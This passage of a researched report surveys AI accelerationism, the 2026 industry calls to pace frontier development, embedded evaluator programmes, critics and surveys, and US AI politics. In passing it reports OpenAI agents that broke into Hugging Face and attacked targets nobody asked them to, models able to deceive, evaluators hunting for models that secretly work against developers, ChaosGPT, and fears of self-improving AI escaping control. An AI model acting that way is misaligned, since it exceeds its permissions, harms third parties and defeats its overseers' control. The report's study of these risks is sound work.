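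Meta is a less clear case. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, published a letter in July 2025 promising "personal superintelligence" that would help people pursue their own goals. He contrasted this with companies that want to automate all valuable work, as Mechanize does. That September he said he would rather misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars than be late to superintelligence. He feared that Meta would miss out, and that fear would disappear if every rival stopped. Meta's stated aim is therefore to be early compared with its competitors, which it could achieve in a slow race as well as a fast one.

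Some newer companies want AI to improve itself. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who had worked on chip design at Google, founded Ricursive Intelligence in 2025 so that AI could design the chips that run AI. AI trained on the improved chips would then design even better ones. This is an explicit plan to speed up AI progress, but it would speed up only the design stage, because a factory still needs months to make each new chip.

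Anthropic also gives reasons for wanting powerful AI soon. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that it could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years, and that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He also worries that authoritarian states will control AI if companies like his don't build it. But he calls building it too fast "reckless", so Anthropic doesn't count as a group that openly tries to speed up AGI.

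### Will AGI come whatever anyone chooses?

Some of these companies' leaders write as if AGI were bound to arrive. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil defend this view at length. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can slow but not stop. Their argument has four steps:

1. Each invention depends on earlier ones, in an order that nobody chose.
2. Once the earlier inventions exist, somebody soon takes the next step. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult discovered the same way of making aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876.
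3. Societies can do without a technology that has good substitutes, such as nuclear power. They can't forgo one that gives a quick and overwhelming advantage, such as nuclear weapons.
4. AI that replaces workers gives that kind of advantage. A cleaner with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms at once.

Cases of simultaneous discovery are good evidence that inventions rarely depend on one genius, but they show what happens once the necessary earlier inventions exist. For AI, the most expensive prerequisite is a huge amount of computing power. Barnett and colleagues use Nvidia's revenue to estimate that enough computing power for a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it. That revenue reflects how many chips Nvidia's customers chose to buy, so if they had bought half as many, enough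 computing power would have become available later.

The essay also cites the Aztecs and the Spanish, who met in 1519 after their societies had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Both had irrigation, currency, bureaucracies and professional armies. But the Aztecs had no steel, guns or ocean-going ships, and the Spanish and their local allies conquered them within two years. The essay lists the wheel among the things that separated civilisations invented independently, but this is a poor example too. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay figures but never built carts, probably because they had no large animals to pull them. So societies may develop many of the same technologies and still differ in the ones that matter most.

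Nuclear weapons support the argument only in part. Nobody stopped the United States from building them or the Soviet Union from following. But President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and today nine do. South Africa built a few and then dismantled them. Controls on enriched uranium helped, because it is hard to make and fairly easy to monitor. The largest AI training runs have a similar bottleneck in chips and data centres. Printed books and encryption software, two of the essay's other examples, spread because people could copy them easily. A finished AI model is also easy to copy, so governments would find it much easier to control training than a stolen model.

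Barnett and colleagues are probably right that machines that can do a whole job will often beat machines that only help with it, but the law can require a person anyway. Regulators require two pilots in large passenger jets, although autopilots can handle most of a flight. Barnett and colleagues accept that people can delay a technology, so they could reply that such rules only cause delay.

Inevitability alone then gives no reason to hurry, as with Vinge's claim that nobody can stop progress. Mechanize ends its essay by asking for software engineers who want to help "accelerate the inevitable". If those engineers can bring automation forward, they share responsibility for the consequences of its early arrival. The essay's case for speed depends on its separate claim that full automation would be good. Mechanize lists benefits to support that claim but hardly discusses what could go wrong.

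Luke Drago, who co-founded the start-up Workshop Labs, replied directly to Mechanize in *Technocalvinism*. He argues that people can still choose which technologies to develop first, even if they can't hold all of them back forever. Buterin's plan to put defensive technologies first depends on the same idea. *Human agency at stake*, an essay on LessWrong, accepts that automation is inevitable but denies that this is what limits people's freedom to act.

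### How executives write about destiny

Other executives imply that AGI is inevitable without arguing for it. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's "The Intelligence Age" and Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace", and finds that both present AGI as the next stage of history. Altman moves from the Stone Age to farming to industry, then describes a path to the Intelligence Age "paved with compute, energy, and human will". He sums up decades of competing research and enormous investments in three words, "deep learning worked". Barkett argues that a reader of such a story sees no point at which anyone could have decided differently.

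He identifies three other habits the essays share. Both writers distance themselves from hype and then make enormous claims. Amodei, for example, says he dislikes AI leaders who talk like prophets, then forecasts that the human lifespan will double. Both mention risks briefly and return to the benefits. They also use "we" to mean sometimes humanity and sometimes their own companies, which makes the companies seem necessary to the future they describe. Neither essay discusses competitors or what the company owes its investors.

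Barkett's reading of Altman is more convincing than his reading of Amodei. In the passage Barkett relies on most, Amodei writes that humanity was already heading towards democracy and the rule of law, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". Amodei is talking about political values, which AI might help to spread, and doesn't claim that history guarantees AGI. Barkett acknowledges that he studied only two essays and no readers, so he can't tell whether the essays convinced anyone that AGI is inevitable. His most useful suggestion is to create public forums where companies must present their interests as interests and identify the points at which their plans could change.

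### The call for a slower pace

In 2026 several of these companies began to say that the pace of development was a choice. In June Anthropic called on AI laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began to build their own successors, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

In July employees of the leading companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which had 1,171 signatures by the end of the month. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. In a copy of the list made on 28 July, 267 of the 1,134 signatures were anonymous. The statement asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development",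 but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down.

Critics replied that the signatories were naive about China, that regulation would help the companies they work for, and that an industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) says all three criticisms have merit. The statement answers the last one by noting that each company is under pressure not to slow down alone. That pressure explains why they want government help with a joint slowdown, but it doesn't stop them from working out the details themselves. John Schulman, a signatory and chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he would like laboratories to start before the government gets involved.

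Amodei went further on 12 September, writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6–12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

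He had thought that the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now that the models could act and deceive, he thought an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

- Companies give outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee. Anthropic promised to do this whatever others did.
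- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and work out how to verify them.

Amodei added that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. He still wants the cures and the growth, but he has changed his view of the safest speed of development.

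The four largest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Their leaders committed to very different things. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed Amodei, but only Altman made a promise that outsiders could later check. He said OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". The next day he said that companies needn't wait for new laws or an exemption from competition law before starting work, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Musk wrote only "Dario is right." Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* quotes Hassabis as saying that Amodei's essay pointed "towards the right path forward", though the details still needed work.

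Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported independent auditors but also wanted to "accelerate and spread" the benefits of AI. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, questioned Amodei's motives.

### What investors hear

Companies have made more ambitious claims to investors. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that while Amodei was calling for restraint, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and boasting of a total addressable market of $30 trillion. That is about a quarter of the world's annual output and half of Besiroglu's figure for the world's wages. Customers would probably spend that much on AI only if it did a large share of all paid work, so the figure seems to assume something close to AGI, even if nobody uses the term.

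A total addressable market is the most that customers could conceivably spend on a kind of product, from all suppliers combined. It isn't a forecast of what a company will earn or a promise to build anything by a given date. Claims like this, including any about AGI in a share prospectus, are therefore weak evidence of how soon a company expects or wants AGI, and better evidence of what it thinks investors will pay for. Warnings need the same caution, because telling investors about a danger makes it harder for them to sue if it comes true.

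Musk's xAI is another example. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that it raised $20 billion to accelerate its infrastructure and AI development. Musk hasn't said how he would combine that acceleration with the slower pace he endorsed. Karpf rejects the idea that anything about AI's future is inevitable. He thinks new technologies follow the money and that regulation can change where the money leads. If he is right, we will learn more from what companies do under pressure from investors than from their essays.

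### Did they keep their promises?

Six days after Amodei's essay, outside experts set a standard for judging the promise about evaluators. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that evaluators should control what they publish and explain what access they had. They should also do no other significant business with the company, and their pay shouldn't depend on what they find.

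Anthropic began to keep its promise on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Six METR employees received office space, company computers and much the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They may publish without approval, although Anthropic can remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data. METR may tell the public what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether METR agrees with the removal.

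Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access, and METR is so far the only evaluator at the highest. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is at the lowest level and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic also names the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to help large firms adopt Anthropic's models, which is hard to reconcile with the Forum's condition about other business. But Amodei has kept his promise to give access to a team such as METR.

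A month later, OpenAI announced its programme with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will look for models that secretly work against their developers. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

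These are serious investigations by credible organisations, but they have less access than Altman promised. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months with "scoped rules of access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports further restrictions, which make the difference from Anthropic's arrangement fairly clear.

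| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Much the same tools as the company's own risk assessors | What each study needs |
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Only two of the four groups seem able to; Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with staff who aren't pre-approved |
| Publishing | No approval needed; a few kinds of information removed | After OpenAI removes confidential information |

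Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal chat. She said conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Shortly before, OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, who said they feared it was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, and he called Altman's words an "awkward overpromise".

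OpenAI says the programme supports its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement it signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the programme may well meet those commitments but doesn't meet Altman's earlier, stronger one. That seems fair, since few people would call someone an employee if they needed permission to talk to most of their colleagues. OpenAI can still fix this, as it describes the programme as a first phase.

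The companies have also slowed some of their own training. OpenAI paused work on its latest model for a little over two weeks in the summer. Anthropic has delayed its next large training run until January. It has also moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to working on safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are following them, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). The staff moves are better evidence of changed priorities than the delay alone, because a company can postpone one training run and make up the time on the next.

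Amodei announced the delay in an essay on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. The company had already raised $81.3 billion, the most ever in an initial public offering, so the announcement put none of that money at risk. He also wrote that voluntary measures aren't enough and proposed a federal law that would include a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei still asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

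Amodei has promised to extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the company's security by January. That would be a harder choice than the original delay, because Anthropic now has shareholders who can sell as soon as they hear the news.

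## How have safety researchers and other scholars responded?

Safety researchers have treated accelerationism as a threat, a joke and an understandable mistake. Scholars outside AI safety often distrust both camps, and some accuse the safety researchers of starting the race they now want to slow. The largest surveys of AI researchers show no majority for going either faster or slower.

### Threat, joke or mistake?

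In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) list accelerationism as a source of catastrophe under malicious use, in a passage about people who might deliberately release AIs that nobody controls. The passage also describes ChaosGPT, a program built on GPT-4 whose maker told it to "destroy humanity", and which got as far as researching nuclear weapons and posting on Twitter. Hendrycks and his co-authors write that accelerationism "could pose a unique threat" and is "alarmingly common" among leading researchers and executives. Their examples are Larry Page, Richard Sutton and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who doesn't mind that humans will lose their place as "the crown of creation".

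That is a harsh place to put it. Hendrycks and colleagues define accelerationism in terms of speed, but the people they quote are talking about AI succeeding humans. Sutton is in no hurry. Andreessen is, but he expects people to stay in charge. The paper's chapter on AI races explains more of the haste, because competition also pushes companies that have no ideology. In that chapter, Hendrycks and colleagues agree with the founders of e/acc that competition among AIs will work like natural selection. They expect it to favour selfish machines that eventually displace people, so they want regulation and international agreements to weaken that competition.

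Other people in the safety community thought e/acc was too silly to answer. When effective altruists discussed it online, one asked whether it was ironic, and another advised ignoring it because its arguments were unusually bad and its supporters had no power. Someone replied that the heads of the software company Notion and of Y Combinator had just adopted the label. Several thought the movement relied on mood and image. Verdon later admitted that he played a character to suit X's algorithm, which supports that view. But the advice to ignore e/acc looked poor within months, once Verdon had prominent friends. Connor Leahy chose to debate him instead.

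Many people who worry about AGI support most other technology. In September 2023, Emmett Shear wrote that if AI was moving at a speed of ten and a pause meant zero, he would aim for one or two. He ran OpenAI for three days that November and later founded an alignment company. Vitalik Buterin's d/acc also treats AI as an exception. Zvi Mowshowitz, one of e/acc's most persistent critics, runs a think tank that advocates looser American rules on shipping and housing.

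A few alignment researchers are optimistic about AGI as well. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in November 2023 that AI is easy to control, because developers can inspect and adjust a neural network in ways that aren't possible with a person. They put the chance of a catastrophic takeover at about 1%. Their argument is more useful to accelerationists than arguments from thermodynamics, because it directly addresses how much risk a delay could remove. It is weaker now that models do much of their work as agents, without their developers watching.

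By autumn 2026 the most prominent warnings concerned the AI companies. Chivers (2026) reported in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, complained that the industry had not taken in the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence. A day later, in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quoted Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. These are personal judgments that nobody can check, but the people making them know the systems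 well.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from leading companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. The concerns raised most often were that power would become concentrated and that progress would speed up out of public view. The interviewees did not agree on a remedy, and some thought certain remedies might do more harm than the problem.

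### Are both camps one family?

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres reject both sides. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists want intelligence to spread through the universe, Rationalists belong to a community that formed around Yudkowsky's writings on clear thinking, and longtermists give great moral weight to the far future. In an April 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies overlap in their members and aims, descend from twentieth-century eugenics, and are used to justify building AGI. They also consider any system without a defined purpose inherently unsafe.

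Torres applied the thesis to e/acc in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, written soon after OpenAI's board dismissed and reinstated Altman in November 2023. Torres would place e/acc and effective altruism an inch apart on a five-foot map of ideologies, with both about three feet from AI ethics, the field that studies harms such as biased algorithms and exploited workers. Torres calls the quarrel between the two movements a "family dispute". They disagree about how dangerous AGI is and whether governments should regulate it, but both want to settle space and accept descendants who aren't biological. Both also want to maximise something, which is energy use for e/acc and roughly the total of good experience for longtermists. Verdon himself said the two movements "align on quite a few things".

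The account of how these movements are related is largely right. Yudkowsky came out of the Extropians, and his institute wanted to bring about the Singularity sooner before it came to want AI stopped. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, joked that he was apparently great friends with cosmists but had never met one. Cosmists do exist, though, and Ben Goertzel published *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010. The acronym leaves out Nick Land, another of e/acc's intellectual ancestors.

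Critics of Gebru and Torres's TESCREAL thesis mostly object to how it groups ideas and people together. Ozy Brennan, writing in the magazine Asterisk, says Gebru and Torres treat very different philosophies as one movement and take thought experiments out of context. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes call TESCREAL a left-wing conspiracy theory that combines contradictory ideas. The New Zealand writer Danyl McLauchlan reports that effective altruists who mainly want to help the poor are astonished to be described as part of a eugenics plot. The philosopher Seth Lazar considers the concept "highly polemical" and says it ignores many other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder".

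Shared ancestry is also a poor guide to policy. MIRI wants a treaty that would halt the work, and e/acc wants no restrictions at all, so treating them as nearly the same would not help a legislator decide how to vote. Torres compares their visions of the distant future, but their dispute is about the next few years. If the danger is real, even someone who isn't a longtermist and cares only about people now alive has reason enough to fear AGI.

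Torres makes a better point about alignment. When safety researchers talk of giving AI "human values", Torres suspects that in practice they mean their own. The question of whose values to use would remain even if every technical problem were solved, and outsiders can reasonably want a say when the people answering it share a background.

### Growth, fate and hype

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, also criticise Gebru's side. They compare a text by MIRI, Andreessen's manifesto, and the research philosophy of DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, by looking at what future each promotes, who wins and loses in it, how each describes technology, and how much choice it leaves to people. They conclude that all three camps, including some critical scholars who think AI's harms are too fundamental for regulation to help, treat AI's course as more fixed than it is.

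The charge fits Andreessen's camp better than the others. Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves report that DAIR wants communities to be free to refuse harmful systems and that MIRI wants governments to have an "off switch". People who thought the outcome was settled would be unlikely to ask for either. The paper also examines only one text per camp, which is a small sample. Its useful part is the warning that governments may neglect ordinary regulation while they argue over extremes.

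The economists O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, call e/acc's faith in technology "clearly problematic" but worry more about its "blind faith in markets". In their view, accelerationists want to manage a twenty-first-century technology with an eighteenth-century economic system, and forget that societies need new institutions as well as new machines. They belong to the post-growth school, which holds that rich countries should stop pursuing GDP growth. They would treat AI as a commons, cap resource use, and favour tools over agents that act on their own. They want caps because efficiency savings tend to disappear when a cheaper process leads people to produce and consume more.

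O'Neill and colleagues distrust markets, and the history of leaded petrol supports them, but they go too far when they say that building AGI in a growth-driven economy would mean training it to pursue exponential growth. Developers choose what they train a model to do, and the economy influences that choice without dictating it. A country that had given up growth could still build AGI with the wrong goals. It might do so more slowly, though, and slower development is most of what safety researchers are asking for.

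Other critics doubt both camps' claim that AGI is imminent. In 2021, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's boasts and turns them into warnings. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat those who promise superintelligence and those who dread it as promoters of the same product. In an April 2025 essay, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will take decades to spread through the economy, much as those of electricity did.

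Accelerationists have used similar doubts when it suited them. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, White House adviser David Sacks said the predictions of doom had been wrong. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, said the idea of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction, according to Lovely in *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, the Slovenian version of an MIT Technology Review article. Both men oppose strict limits on AI, a position that doesn't require believing AGI is near.

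One disappointing release was weak evidence even then, and the events of 2026 have made the verdict based on it look hasty. Narayanan and Kapoor's position has held up better, since a model can be very capable long before most businesses have reorganised around it. But their argument is about how AI spreads through the economy, and the feared loop of AI improving AI could happen inside a few companies that adopt their own tools immediately.

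### Did safety advocates hasten AGI?

Torres writes that the TESCREAL ideologies "sparked the race to build AGI in the first place". Part of this is well documented. Cade Metz describes in his book *Genius Makers* (2021) how Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who wanted money for a company that would build AGI, spoke at the Institute's Singularity Summit in 2010. Peter Thiel helped pay for the conference and gave a party for it at his house, where Hassabis secured a meeting to pitch the company. Thiel became the first big investor in the company, DeepMind. Legg already feared the technology they were building, and in 2011 he called AI his "number one risk for this century", ahead of an engineered plague.

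Fear of AGI is also prominent in OpenAI's early documents. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. That May he emailed Musk that stopping people from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". They announced OpenAI in December. Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and received a board seat.

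The pattern repeated when people who thought OpenAI was too careless left to found a rival, Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had backed DeepMind and Yudkowsky's institute, led Anthropic's first investment round, which raised 124 million dollars in 2021. So money and people from the safety movement helped start three of today's leading laboratories.

Safety research has also sped up AI development. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train an AI on people's judgments of its behaviour, partly as a step towards alignment. OpenAI later used a version of it to turn a raw language model into ChatGPT. Christiano defended the work in 2023, arguing that holding it back would at best have created an overhang, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then caught up suddenly. His argument is reasonable, but accelerationists make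 the same one, and people can use it to excuse almost any advance.

Much of the race began outside the safety movement. Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto built the neural network that revived the field in 2012, and Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Google had the money to build on both without help from anyone who feared extinction. The safety movement's clearest effect was to create competitors. OpenAI bet on very large language models earlier and more heavily than its rivals, and its release of ChatGPT made them hurry. Without OpenAI, AGI would probably be further off, though nobody can say whether by one year or five.

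Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start openai", but in 2021 Yudkowsky had condemned OpenAI's launch as a blow to humanity's chances of survival. The founders who reasoned that they had better build AGI before someone worse did bear the most blame, because each laboratory they started gave the other founders another rival to fear.

### What pace do AI researchers prefer?

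Since 2016, AI Impacts, the research group led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In 2023 it asked them what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, assuming that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. This assumption removes the worry that a careless rival or China would pull ahead, so the answers show what researchers think of speed itself.

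AI Impacts asked the question again in December 2024 and published the answers in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main results.

| Preferred pace | 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% | 9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% | About 25% |
| Current speed | 26.9% | 29% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% | 34% (both "faster" answers together) |
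| Much faster | 15.6% | |

The later figures add up to only 97%, and Portfolio doesn't explain the gap. In 2023, 38% of the researchers preferred a faster pace and 35% preferred a slower one. A year later the two groups were equal. The share who preferred a slower pace hadn't grown overall, but more of that group now wanted a much slower pace.

Over the same period, the researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, rose from 5% to 10%, and 72% wanted society to give safety research more priority. So many of them see a serious danger and still don't want to slow down. They may expect great benefits, or doubt that extra time would help. In 2023, more than half of those asked also thought that people's concerns about future AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of the research.

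AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls its survey the largest of its kind at the time, which appears to be wrong, since 2,778 researchers took part in 2023. Only about 10% of the people invited replied. The organisers think researchers at the leading companies are underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. The survey was answered before the Hugging Face attack and the acceleration that alarmed Amodei.

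A newer survey suggests opinion may have shifted since. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026, and that almost 40% wanted to slow the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, says that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development. He is probably describing the same survey and including those who want a complete stop.

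With 103 respondents, the margin of error would be nearly ten percentage points either way even if the sample were perfectly random. Cybernews also asked whether to slow the most advanced systems, while AI Impacts asked which pace would make respondents most hopeful, so the two sets of results can't be used to show a trend. Nearly two-thirds of the Cybernews respondents found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Yet 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be fairly or very good, while 29% expected it to be bad.

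## What have the advocates of speed won in politics, and what does the public want?

Opponents of AI limits have won President Trump's support, but they have not secured the law they want most, a federal one that overrides state AI rules. Most Americans disagree with them. In one 2026 poll, voters who thought AI was moving too quickly outnumbered those who thought it too slow by ten to one. AI companies and investors spent heavily on both sides of the argument in the November 2026 midterms, but a Democratic wave makes it hard to tell what effect the spending had.

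### Alliance for the Future

Brian Chau, a former machine-learning engineer who wrote a newsletter about AI, founded the lobbying group Alliance for the Future in Washington in 2024. The group's *About Us* page lists Verdon, the founder of e/acc, as a board member and the computer scientist Perry Metzger as chairman. Chau said that e/acc had positions on the meaning of life and that his group was more practical.

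In its manifesto, Alliance for the Future blames decades of stagnation for America's bitter politics and expects AI to end the stagnation. The founders oppose licences and new agencies because they think established companies would use them to shut out competitors. They want the law to ban harmful acts instead of technologies. They point out that fraud is a crime whatever software the criminal uses, and that nobody punishes every C++ programmer when one of them hacks a bank.

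That approach suits fraud, because a court can find the culprit afterwards and make them pay, but it works less well for very large accidents, which is why governments inspect aircraft before anything goes wrong. The manifesto also compares regulating AI to regulating statistics, but SB 1047, the California bill the group fought, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train.

State senator Scott Wiener wrote that bill to make developers guard against catastrophic misuse and accidents. Transformer's *Alliance for the Future director Brian Chau has history of racist, sexist remarks* says the group made several false claims in its campaign, including that a new state office could jail developers for the "thoughtcrime" of doing AI research. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Much larger opponents, including OpenAI and Meta, also lobbied against it, so the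 Alliance probably deserves little credit for the veto. Wiener won a seat in Congress two years later.

The group's website now lists Chau as its former executive director and still describes the organisation as new. It is unclear whether the group still operates. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group with a similar name, has no evident connection to it. Some observers count Alliance for a Better Future among the industry's allies, although its chairman called for "real and strong guardrails" in its *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards*.

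### Leading the Future

Leading the Future, the super PAC launched in August 2025, has far more money. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, lists gifts of $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, and $25 million from Greg and Anna Brockman.

The network spends through several smaller groups. Think Big supports Democrats, American Mission supports Republicans, and Building the Future joined them late in the campaign. A non-profit, Build American AI, pays for advertisements about legislation. It doesn't have to disclose its donors, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

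This structure lets the same donors help a Democrat in one district and a "Trump conservative" in another. Gold's *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (2025) reports that the phrase comes from an ad for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, and that the ad didn't mention AI directly. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that the strategists copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that did well in 2024 by talking about whatever mattered to voters instead of its own industry.

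Leading the Future's main demand is a single federal AI law that would override, or "preempt", state laws. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, reports the industry's argument that 50 different sets of rules would slow development and help China. This complaint is reasonable, especially for small developers who can't afford many lawyers, and cars have national safety standards for much the same reason. But a single national law could be strict or almost empty. If Congress overrides the states before it agrees on rules of its own, the most powerful AI systems could end up subject to hardly any rules.

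Leading the Future opposes limits on AI but doesn't campaign for the Singularity or for AGI to arrive sooner. In its launch statement, the group says its mission is to keep the United States the global leader in AI (Georgia CEO, *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership*, 2025). Some of its donors, such as Andreessen, want more than that, but a politician can accept the group's support without having an opinion about superintelligence.

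### What has the Trump administration done?

Trump's officials adopted the language of speed from the start. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety. Three days later he signed one on "removing barriers" to American leadership in AI. In Paris that February, Vice-President JD Vance said, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." Tech Policy Press links this style of politics to Nick Land's ideas and to e/acc. But officials publicly cite mostly economic growth and competition with China, and a government could act for those reasons without having heard of e/acc.

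Turning this language into law has been harder.

| Date | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order and signs his own | Agencies review or drop policies that might hold back AI |
| July 2025 | The Senate removes a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill | States keep their powers |
| July 2025 | The White House publishes an AI action plan, and Trump orders faster permits for data centres | Federal agencies speed up construction where they can |
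| December 2025 | Trump orders the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatens to withhold some broadband money | States come under pressure, but their laws stand unless a court strikes them down |
| March 2026 | The White House asks Congress to override state AI laws | Congress had not done so by the midterms |
| September 2026 | Six technology companies sign a voluntary accord with Trump | Companies promise internal controls and outside audits, which nobody can enforce |

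The first July 2025 entry records the worst defeat for opponents of limits. The House had passed the ban, but it failed in the Senate after members of both parties objected, according to Fortune (2025). Senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it. An executive order can't replace such a law, because it only tells federal officials what to do. Build American AI has since urged Congress to adopt the March 2026 framework, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry’s Dark Money*.

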